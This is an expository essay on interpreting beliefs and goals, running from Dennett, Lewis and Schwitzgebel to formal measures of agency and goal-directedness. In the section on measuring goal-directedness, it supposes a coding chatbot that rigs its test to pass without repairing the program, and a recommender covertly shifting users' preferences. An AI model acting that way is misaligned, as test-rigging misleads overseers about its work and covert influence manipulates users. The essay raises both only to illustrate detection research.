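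Giving up strict logic also makes it unclear what the assumption of rationality rules out. Stich asks whether Descartes *ought* to have believed his theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right or only that there is food. He doubts that we know what these questions mean. Dennett had been wary of writing some error into the standard, which he compared to adding a rule to chess that a game still counts as legal with up to a certain number of illegal moves.

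Dennett sometimes suggested that natural selection would supply the missing standard, since creatures with mostly false beliefs would die out. In reply, Stich cites an experiment on rats. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one such episode the rats avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. If the rats believed that the flavour had made them ill, they were wrong, but jumping to that conclusion may well keep wild rats alive. Selection can favour a way of forming beliefs that is usually wrong, provided that its mistakes do little harm.

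It seems best for an interpretationist to assume rationality at first and then add whatever limits of memory or reasoning improve the predictions. Stich finds a version of this approach in Dennett's own writing, calls it the "soft line", and prefers it to the strict one. The chess comparison then loses its force, because nobody has to fix a permitted amount of error in advance. The description should include the boy's weakness at sums because it helps predict what change he will give for the next quarter.

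### Two maps of Princeton

Unlike a slip in arithmetic, some inconsistencies last for years because the person never compares the beliefs involved. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described one of his own. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway would be at least 50 degrees apart, so the third would be false.

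In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. An interpreter who combined Lewis's three beliefs and credited him with everything that followed from them would have to conclude that he believed, for example, that Princeton is in France. Lewis didn't believe that. He also didn't believe the contradiction itself, because he never accepted all three statements together.

He explained that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, and that different fragments were active in different situations. One included the belief that the street ran east–west, another included the belief that the railway ran north–south, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he avoided contradictions in his reasoning by not combining them. When he did combine them, he immediately changed his beliefs and concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

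Lewis was inclined to think that a fragment includes whatever follows from the beliefs in it. If so, the account makes some odd predictions. The fragment with the east–west street also contains the belief that the railway runs within 40 degrees of east–west, and so closer to east–west than to north–south. Suppose Lewis relied on this fragment in the shops and on the other one at the station. He might have told someone in a shop that the trains went east, and someone at the station that Nassau Street ran north. An interpreter who insisted on one consistent set would have to drop one of his three beliefs, and would then get some of these answers wrong.

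People often have information they can use for one purpose but not another. Someone may be able to type a door code but not say it aloud. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that fragmented models are better placed than unified ones to handle such cases. Egan also considers it an open problem how to construct fragmented models and how to judge the rationality of the people they describe.

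If an interpreter could add fragments without limit, fragmentation could explain any behavior. The interpreter could assign the lemonade seller a new fragment for every sale and conclude that he is never bad at sums, but believes something different about quarters each time. To avoid this, the interpreter has to specify in advance which situations activate which fragment, then test whether the fragments predict behavior that wasn't used to choose them. Each extra fragment also has to improve the predictions enough to justify the longer description.

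In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Jonathan Bennett proposed that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He had a different problem in mind, but the condition helps here. Lewis's two fragments meet it, because each would guide many different acts, such as giving directions, sketching a map or guessing where the sun will set. A fragment that covers only the sale of one glass of lemonade does not meet it, because there are no other episodes for it to unify.

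By the definition Lewis preferred, he believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, because a belief counts if at least one fragment contains it. But he allowed that another sensible definition counts only what every fragment contains. By that definition, he believed only one of the three claims, that the street and the railway were parallel.

### Neither yes nor no

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that some questions about belief have no yes-or-no answer. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, he defends dispositionalism, a rival to representationalism. On his version, believing something means being disposed to act, feel and think in the ways people usually associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to go there for a beer, say there is some if asked, and feel surprised to find none. Someone with most of these dispositions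 has the belief, and someone with hardly any doesn't. A person with a mixture may be in between, in which case it is misleading to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't.

Schwitzgebel's best-known case comes from *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, and argues sincerely and well that all races are equally intelligent. But her spontaneous reactions don't match her arguments. On the first day of class, the black students never look bright to her. When one of them makes an insightful comment, she is more surprised than she would be if a white student had made it, and this affects how she runs the discussion and marks essays. Schwitzgebel holds that it isn't quite right to say either that she believes all races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't.

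Juliet would put her confidence in racial equality close to 100% and would defend it in an argument, but the rest of her conduct only partly fits that belief. This is different from being unsure. A person who gives rain a 50% chance has a definite opinion about the weather and will act on it consistently when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

One could also describe Juliet as having two of Lewis's fragments, one for seminars on race and another for marking. This predicts a good deal, but it has trouble with cases where both tendencies appear at once. While defending equality, Juliet may feel surprised when a black student makes a good point in her support. Lewis's fragments take turns, each consistent while it is active, but here both seem to be active together. Egan's account, in which information is available for some purposes and not others, fits better, since arguing and noticing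 are different purposes and Juliet can do both at the same time. Schwitzgebel's account fits easily, but partly because it claims less. It permits almost any mixture of dispositions, so anyone who wants to predict Juliet still has to find out which ones she has.

### What comes in degrees

Several of these philosophers allow that having beliefs is a matter of degree, but they don't all mean the same thing by this. Dennett accepts degrees in how accurate the predictions are, as his noisy frames suggest. Stich doesn't think accuracy can settle whether someone has beliefs at all. Dennett had granted that it would be upsetting to discover that some "people" were puppets that Martians controlled remotely. Stich points out that this discovery wouldn't make the puppets any less predictable, yet we would stop counting them as believers.

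An attribution can also cover a wider or narrower range of situations. Range is separate from accuracy, since "Lewis thinks the street runs east–west" might be right every time in the shops and useless at the station. Bennett requires a certain breadth before we can talk of beliefs at all. He says that Dennett explained the value of breadth better than anyone but never made it a condition. For Lewis and Egan, a belief can guide behaviour on some occasions or for some purposes and not others, although on Lewis's preferred definition a person simply believes something if one fragment includes it. Schwitzgebel also counts range, since he treats Juliet as an in-between case largely because her conduct in one kind of situation doesn't carry over to another.

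Attitudes also differ in richness. An accountant has more beliefs about money than the lemonade seller, and more finely divided ones, even if both are equally easy to predict at a lemonade stand. Dennett accepts a continuum from devices with a handful of crude "beliefs" to human beings. On Stich's approach, richness also matters because we hesitate to say that someone shares our belief if they draw very few of the conclusions we would draw from it. Fodor and Lepore object to any account that ties a person's beliefs to what the interpreter could say. A three-year-old who hears a parent talking about the analytic–synthetic distinction, a piece of technical philosophy, can rightly think that the parent has beliefs about it that the child could neither understand nor express.

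Finally, there may be no exact point at which someone starts to count as a believer, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a person stops being bald. Stich accepts this kind of vagueness for particular beliefs. He uses Dennett's example, in which a Frenchman called Jacques shoots another, Pierre, in Trafalgar Square. Sherlock arrests Jacques on the spot, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four men believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but their states of mind have little else in common. Stich replies that to count as the same belief, these states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation, and "similar enough" has no sharp boundary. Dennett and Schwitzgebel also accept blurred thresholds.

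Even Fodor and Lepore, who think it is a plain fact whether someone has a given belief, accept that there can be vague cases. They note that nobody can say exactly where a mountain ends and the valley begins, but that mountains don't exist because we can talk about them. Juliet's case is somewhat different. Her tendencies to argue for equality and to be surprised might both be definite and easy to measure, but measuring them more precisely wouldn't settle whether she has the belief.

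## The thermostat and the gridworld triangle: goal-seeker or mechanism

Juliet and the lemonade seller clearly have some beliefs and goals, though it was hard to say which. It isn't clear that a thermostat has any. Dennett was happy to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough, but he called this way of talking a crutch that an engineer can do without. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate which of two descriptions makes a system's behaviour more probable. One describes the system as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. The other describes it as an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes.

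### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

Saying that a thrown stone "wants to reach the ground" correctly predicts where it ends up, but not that it follows a parabola. To predict the parabola as well, we would have to attribute more wishes to the stone, and Newton's laws are simpler. The stone is therefore better described as a device.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. Its policy network, a neural network, can play well by reacting to the current board, without searching through future moves. Describing it as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But that description is short partly because it leaves out how to find good moves, so an observer who can't play Go can't predict much from it.

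Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the boundary because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett compares the claim that a thermostat does what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees with the claim that its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The switch rule predicts slightly better. If the room has cooled from 70 to 67, we would expect the heating to be on given the goal, but the switch is still open.

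Bennett therefore doesn't think the thermostat qualifies as having a goal. He had argued earlier that talk of goals has to unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* he imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single stimulus always produces a single movement, so there is nothing for "it wants food" to unify. If an animal instead gets food in many different ways, in response to different signals, we can predict that it will go after a rabbit *somehow*. A thermostat has no such range of methods, so if the boiler breaks, it won't heat the room another way, such as by lighting a fire.

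In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that within their mathematical framework every system can be read, like Dennett's lectern, as having some goal and some beliefs, though the reading may be trivial. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.

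### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

An observer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal to test, so Orseau and colleagues average over all the candidates. Let *x* be the inputs a system has received and *y* the outputs it has produced. Each candidate device *d* gives those outputs a probability, *d*(*y* | *x*), and has a prior weight *w*, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weighted average is the device mixture:

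M_device(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_d · *d*(*y* | *x*)

The agent mixture has the same form, but its candidates are utility functions:

M_agent(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w*_u · π_u(*y* | *x*)

Here π_u is the probability that an agent with utility function *u* would have acted this way. The agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise chooses evenly among the remaining actions. Because the error rate ε is unknown, the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1.

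Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | *x*, *y*) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

The logarithm of the ratio between the two mixtures' probabilities is the difference between their logarithmic scores, so it measures how much better the goal-seeking mixture predicts the behavior than the mechanical one. Averaging also penalizes complexity, because a mixture that spreads its weight over many candidates gives less weight to the one that fits. A mixture's probability for a whole trajectory is the product of its forecasts for each step, made from the earlier steps alone, so the comparison already works as a kind of held-out prediction.

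### Ten steps in one context

Suppose a system has four possible moves, and an observer gives each of four possible goals a weight of 1/4. The system takes ten steps, always in the same context, and one of the goals has the same single best move at every step. To keep the sums short, we ignore what the other three goals contribute.

If *k* of the ten moves are best, the agent mixture gives the trajectory a probability of 1/4 × 1/11 × 1/C(10, *k*) × (1/3)^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* steps out of ten. The factor of 1/3 appears because each mistake could have been any of three moves. For devices, Orseau and colleagues weight every set of probabilities for the four moves equally, which gives the trajectory a probability of 3!/13! times the product of the factorials of the four move counts.

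With ten best moves, the agent mixture gives 1/44 and the device mixture gives 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286. The probability that the system is an agent is 286/(286 + 44), or about 0.87.

| Moves | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best | 1/44 | 1/286 | 0.87 |
| Nine best, one mistake | 1/1,320 | 1/2,860 | 0.68 |
| Eight best, two different mistakes | 1/17,820 | 1/25,740 | 0.59 |
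| Eight best, the same mistake twice | 1/17,820 | 1/12,870 | 0.42 |

The result is as high as 0.87, even though ten identical moves don't look especially purposeful, because the agent mixture is narrower than the device mixture. In the agent mixture, one move is best and mistakes are spread evenly over the others, while the device mixture covers every possible combination of habits. Suppose the device mixture instead contained only four rules, one for each direction, such as "nearly always go up", with mistakes spread in the same way. The two mixtures would then give identical probabilities, and the result would be exactly 0.5.

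The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the system repeats its mistake. Repetition counts as evidence against the system being an agent, because the formula assumes that agents make mistakes only at random, while a device can have a habit of making a certain wrong move. But the boy selling lemonade is consistently weak at subtraction, so his mistakes aren't random. A test like this could therefore count them as evidence that he has no goals, when they only show that he makes a different kind of mistake from the one the formula allows.

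### The triangle and the balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a gridworld, a simulated world of square cells. They chose a path for a triangle that moves up, down, left or right among walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Treated as an agent, the triangle could have any of four goals, one for each balloon, and they assume it knows the best route from every cell. Treated as a device, it reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell ahead. That gives 24 contexts and about 280 trillion possible rules, before allowing for mistakes.

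The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability each mixture assigned to the path, so lower is better. One unit is about 1.44 bits.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
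| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds for the blue balloon are about 100,000 to 1, even though the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so even an inefficient route to it can be strong evidence of a goal. A triangle that sees only one cell ahead would be unlikely to get there at all.

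The wall-follower is a less convincing case. Orseau and colleagues think that once someone states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right", it is no longer tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. Bennett would presumably agree. But avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals, so the numbers show only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon.

The method gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, but giving each move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.63, better than either mixture. Because the method assumes that every path comes from one of its agents or one of its devices, it can assign a high probability to one description even when both are poor.

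### Letting the agent change its mind

In another experiment, the triangle started towards one balloon, then turned and went to the green one. A goal could explain each half of the path, but no single goal explains both. The device mixture scored 64.49 and the agent mixture 92.14, where lower is better, so the triangle looked like a mechanism.

Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change goals, using a switching prior. At step *t*, the agent keeps its current goal with probability *t*/(*t* + 1) and otherwise draws a new one. This improved the agent's score from 92.14 to 30.30 (lower is better), much better than the device's. The mixture also showed when each goal became likely. After the triangle turned back, its destination remained unclear until it entered the middle corridor.

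Allowing for goal changes adds a penalty of about 4.6 units even if the agent never changes its goal in 100 steps. The penalty for switching to a particular goal at step 20 is about 4.4 units, made up of ln 21 for the switch and ln 4 for the choice of goal. That is worthwhile when one switch saves more than 60 units. It would be a bad way to explain every step separately, because recording which of four moves the triangle made takes only 1.39 units.

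This seems a good way to treat a system that is coherent for a while and then changes course. It also shows that a poor score for one fixed goal is weak evidence that a system has no goals. But the switching prior only allows for a change of goal and doesn't include what made the triangle turn back.

### When any agent can be rewritten as a device

The gridworld devices were about as short-sighted as possible. Orseau and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a universal simplicity prior, which treats every computer program as a possible device and gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2^(−*n*). The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised this kind of mixture, which predicts almost as well as the best program, given enough data.

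Some of those programs contain a planner, which reads in a goal, works out the best move and makes it. If a general planner takes *c* bits to write, then any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding about *c* bits. The agent mixture can therefore never lead the device mixture by more than about *c* bits, however many moves are observed. Suppose *c* is 1,000, and predictions based on a goal are half a bit better per move than those of any short reactive rule. Over a million moves, the goal-based predictions beat the reactive rule by 500,000 bits, but they beat the universal device mixture by at most 1,000.

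A lead of 1,000 bits would still make "agent" overwhelmingly probable. But the size of the lead would depend on the length of a planner in the chosen programming language, and further observation couldn't increase it. The trick also works in reverse, since we can describe a thermostat as an agent with a few extra bits by using a utility function that gives one point for obeying a certain switch rule and nothing for disobeying it.

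One possible remedy is a speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. Planning is slow, so redescribing an agent as a device would incur a much larger penalty. But the agent mixture isn't penalised for its planning time, and Orseau and colleagues concede that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals. This looks ad hoc, since the theory gives no reason to double the penalty rather than triple it. The underlying problem, as with AlphaGo, is how much to penalise a goal description for the computation needed to turn it into predictions.

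Abel and colleagues conclude that any verdict on whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand, including where to draw the system's boundary and what counts as a meaningful goal. This is compatible with Dennett's claim that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact, provided one says what the stance is being compared with. Once someone fixes the goals, the devices and their weights, the result can be calculated. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues for a stricter view, that observing behaviour isn't enough to detect agency because systems that behave alike can have very different internal mechanisms.

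### What it wants, or how badly it plans

The triangle that took 66 steps to the blue balloon might have wanted the balloon and planned badly, or it might have wanted to take exactly that route and planned perfectly. Orseau and colleagues exclude the second possibility by fixing the list of goals and the kind of mistakes an agent can make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor how well it plans.

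They split an agent into a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and all its biases. They also assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is.

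A thermostat is simple enough to show how this works. It heats when the room is cold and stops when the room is warm. All of these combinations produce that behaviour:

| What the thermostat wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| A room near 68 degrees | Sensibly |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | Heats when cold and stops when warm, whatever the reward |
| One point for heating when cold or stopping when warm | Takes the action with the most points now |
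| Minus one point for heating when cold or stopping when warm | Takes the action with the fewest points now |
| A room as far as possible from 68 degrees | Sensibly, but for the opposite of what it wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate pairs. Simplicity doesn't rule them out. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A few extra instructions that apply the planner to the reward turn a program for any pair into a program for the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A few extra instructions also turn a program for the behaviour into a program for any of the degenerate pairs, so these are all close to the minimum complexity. The last row has only two more minus signs than the first. Penalising running time as well doesn't single out the sensible pair either, at least if planners can read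 the code of a reward function.

They also conjecture that the description a reasonable person would give of a human being is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational. These examples show that the reasonable description is long, but not that a shorter one would reproduce the same behaviour. If people really do have goals and flawed ways of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour may well contain both. A degenerate reward of "one point for doing what this person would do" would then contain the person's real goals.

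That objection doesn't apply to the pair with two minus signs, which is almost as simple as the sensible pair, however short the sensible one is. The two pairs also make exactly the same predictions, so predictive payoff can't favor either one. An interpretationist can reply that Dennett's recipe starts by assuming that the system is rational, and that a planner which reliably gets the worst possible result isn't. This seems a fair reply, but it means that the interpreter has to supply the assumption of rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, and think people must share many of them, since people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes.

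Armstrong and Mindermann give a less contrived example of rival goals, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She may call because she wants the money and is relying on the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has concluded from his manner that he holds the one better hand. Examining the procedure in Alice's head might show which goal she has, if we knew what its parts stood for. In practice we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but they point out that we would still be assuming a great deal about how her behaviour on the two occasions is related.

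### Assumptions that restore an answer

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested several such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They first assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. This rules out a planner that changes arbitrarily from one task to the next, but not one that always seeks the opposite of what it wants. So they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what it wants in some of the tasks.

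Shah and colleagues simulated their agents, so they knew the true rewards. The agents moved around gridworlds of 14 by 14 cells with seven rewarding or harmful squares, and had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The researchers used a neural network to infer both the planner and the rewards, then calculated how much true reward an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards perfectly. When they gave the network the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, the agent would earn 89.5% of the best possible score. When they gave it none but started it with a near-optimal planner, the figure was 86.4%. Without that starting point, it was 2.6%.

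Yet the network without the starting point was the best at predicting what the agents would do after the experimenters moved the walls. For an agent that planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of the moves, compared with 63.6% for the network that assumed near-optimal planning. Its planner and rewards were probably fitted to each other, so they predicted well together, but the rewards would not work with any other planner. This is a problem for treating held-out prediction as sufficient evidence of a particular goal. Accurate prediction supports the combination of goal and planner, and an interpreter who wants to use the goal separately needs a reason to trust how the two were separated.

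A wrong assumption about planning can also worsen the results. The same method averaged only 67.0% when it assumed that every agent was optimal, because some agents made random mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far an agent can depart from several standard models of planning before the inferred reward becomes unreliable.

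Even if we assume the right planner, an agent's behaviour doesn't fully determine its rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that one can add a bonus for each situation when the agent enters it and subtract the bonus when the agent leaves, with an adjustment for delay, without changing what the agent does. This ambiguity is much less serious than confusing a goal with its opposite, because the agent still ranks its options the same way.

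Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a weaker assumption than a full model of planning. For each agent they observe, someone declares a limit on how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible. They then rule out any reward function under which the agent would fall short by more than that limit. Since the agents share a goal, each new agent can only narrow the set of remaining reward functions. If the limits are right, enough varied agents can reveal what an ideal agent would want, even when none of them is close to ideal. But this method can't rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, because all behaviour is equally good under it, so Kim and colleagues have to exclude it separately.

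## The mouse and the cheese: measuring how far behaviour serves a goal

A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, so Kim and colleagues had to exclude it separately. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), citing Dennett, proposes a measure based on prediction, which doesn't need that extra rule. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, is the amount by which attributing a goal to a system predicts its behaviour better than random choice does. Assuming that an agent is indifferent between all outcomes gives no reason to expect one action rather than another, so it predicts no better than chance.

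### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a gridworld, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and gets it by moving that way. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The observer first picks out a decision, here the direction the mouse takes, and a candidate goal. The goal is a utility function over something the decision might affect. In this case, its value is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

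The observer then needs a forecast of what an agent with that goal would do. The forecast should allow for mistakes, since a mouse can want cheese and sometimes miss it. So for each level of success the mouse could attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that attains it, with randomness measured by entropy. Such a forecast assumes nothing about the mouse except how good it is at getting cheese. It doesn't assume, for instance, that the mouse makes more mistakes when the cheese is on the left.

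For a single decision, all these forecasts have the same form. In situation *s*, the agent takes action *d* with probability

π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[U | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_*d′* exp(β · E[U | *d′*, *s*])

where E[U | *d*, *s*] is the utility the agent can expect from that action. The number β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β rises it takes the better action more and more often.

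Next, the observer picks the β whose forecast fits the mouse best. For the 80% mouse this is ln 2, which gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + ½), or 0.8. The last step is to subtract the score of random choice:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | *s*) − log(1/*n*_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, the sum runs over its decisions, and *n*_D is the number of options at each one. When there are several decisions in a row, the forecast also accounts for what the agent can expect to gain later.

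For the mouse, the forecast scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random choice scores ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A mouse that always heads for the cheese gets 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit, and one that does so nine times in ten gets 0.37 nats.

The baseline is random choice rather than a mechanical rule, so a thermostat that heats a room exactly when it is cold would also get the highest possible score.

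### Three guarantees and an oddity

MacDermott and colleagues proved three things about the measure. The first is that doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because neither change affects what an agent prefers. A simpler method that fixes β at 1 lacks this property. Under that method, doubling the utilities improves the forecast for a mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had started wanting cheese more. For the 80% mouse, the forecast worsens from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than predicting a random choice.

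The second is that the score is zero for random behaviour, never falls below zero, and reaches its maximum when the system always takes a uniquely best action. That maximum grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that makes ten perfect left-or-right choices can score 6.9, ten times as much as after one, because ten successes are much harder to explain by luck. A higher total therefore means more evidence of a goal, but not necessarily a stronger desire.

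The third is that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Suppose a coding chatbot can either repair a program or rig its test, and the test passes either way. The chatbot then scores zero for the goal of passing the test. If it repairs the program nine times in ten, it scores 0.37 for the goal of working code. The choice is no evidence of whether the chatbot cares about passing tests, so the zero doesn't show that it is indifferent to them.

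Oddly, a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because the observer may choose a negative β, which describes an agent that reliably takes the worse option. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and neither mouse's record looks accidental. They also suggest a simple correction, making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random choice.

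Like the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, the correction assumes that agents pursue their goals. Without the correction, a score of 0.69 doesn't show whether the mouse will eat the cheese.

### When the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing which. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. Their extension of the measure scores the behaviour against every utility function in a chosen class and keeps the highest score. If the class covers every preference a mouse could have about one piece of cheese, there are effectively three candidates: wanting it, wanting to avoid it, and not caring.

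Larger classes of utility functions can bring back the trick with the lectern, because any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by looking only at the effects of actions. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. For a coding chatbot, the target has to be a later effect, such as whether the program works. An alternative would be to penalise complicated utility functions, as Orseau and colleagues did.

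Another of their theorems shows that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore also look goal-directed about tomorrow. This lets an observer look for signs of the goal without waiting a week, but it also limits what the score can show. If a chatbot's code pleases the customer only by working, the chatbot will score at least as high for working code as for a pleased customer, whichever of the two it is really after.

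### The windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a gridworld of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the goal in the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, the wind has a 30% chance of blowing the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

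In one experiment, the agent always played perfectly, and the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. They scored the agent first on the real reward and then on the best reward a small neural network could find.

| Goal squares | Score for the real reward | Score for the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
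| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, because more behaviours would succeed and success is therefore weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score for the fitted reward stays high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that counts only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the broader goal it was solving for. In the first row, the fitted reward scores slightly lower than the real one, which suggests that the search missed the best candidate. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this can happen, and treat the search's results as a lower bound.

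In the other experiment, the agent sometimes moved at random instead of taking the best step. With random moves 10% of the time, it scored only 2.4 for the real reward and 26.1 for the fitted one. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The scores for the real reward were probably low because the measure is based on agents that make a mistake less often when it would lose them more reward, whereas this agent was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assumed instead that all mistakes are equally likely, so they would presumably have found it easier to identify this agent's goal.

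The measure also depends on where the system happens to go. MacDermott and colleagues note that two agents that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move may lead them to different parts of the grid. The observer must also be able to run other behaviours in the same environment, which is easy in CliffWorld and much harder for a chatbot talking to customers.

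### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are versions of the mouse example.

Rajcic and Søgaard first take away the cheese. Every strategy is now equally good at getting it, so even a mouse wandering at random is playing optimally. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. By the third theorem, however, the score is zero. They answer that zero is also the highest score available, so every behaviour achieves the maximum. This doesn't seem to help them, because a score of zero means that attributing the goal doesn't improve the predictions, even when zero is the maximum.

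They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs. They say that whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how we set up the model. That is true, but the different models concern different goals. The mouse scores zero if all that matters is ending up in the hole, but a mouse that hurries can score higher if it also matters how soon it gets there.

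Their objection about detail is harder to answer. For any goal, one can add a further condition and ask whether the system wants that too. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese? Would cream cheese do? Would legal ownership of the cheese satisfy it? Experiments can settle some of these questions. If the mouse chooses cheddar over brie 80% of the time, "it wants cheese" is no better than chance at predicting that choice, while "it wants cheddar" is better by 0.19 nats. But there will always be conditions that nobody has tested, and some that will never affect what the mouse does. On Dennett's view, there need be no further fact about whether the mouse wants those, just as there was none about Ella when Jones and Brown did equally well.

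Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse. Each mouse now chooses based on what the other does, which creates a loop in the causal diagram, and the method only works on diagrams without loops. Dividing time into steps removes the loop, because each mouse then responds to the other's last move. Even then, if one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse may be counting on that. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. People deal with this by thinking only two or three levels deep, and an observer could attribute the same limit to mice. The objection shows that a goal can take too much computation to measure, but Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure a goal isn't evidence that it is absent.

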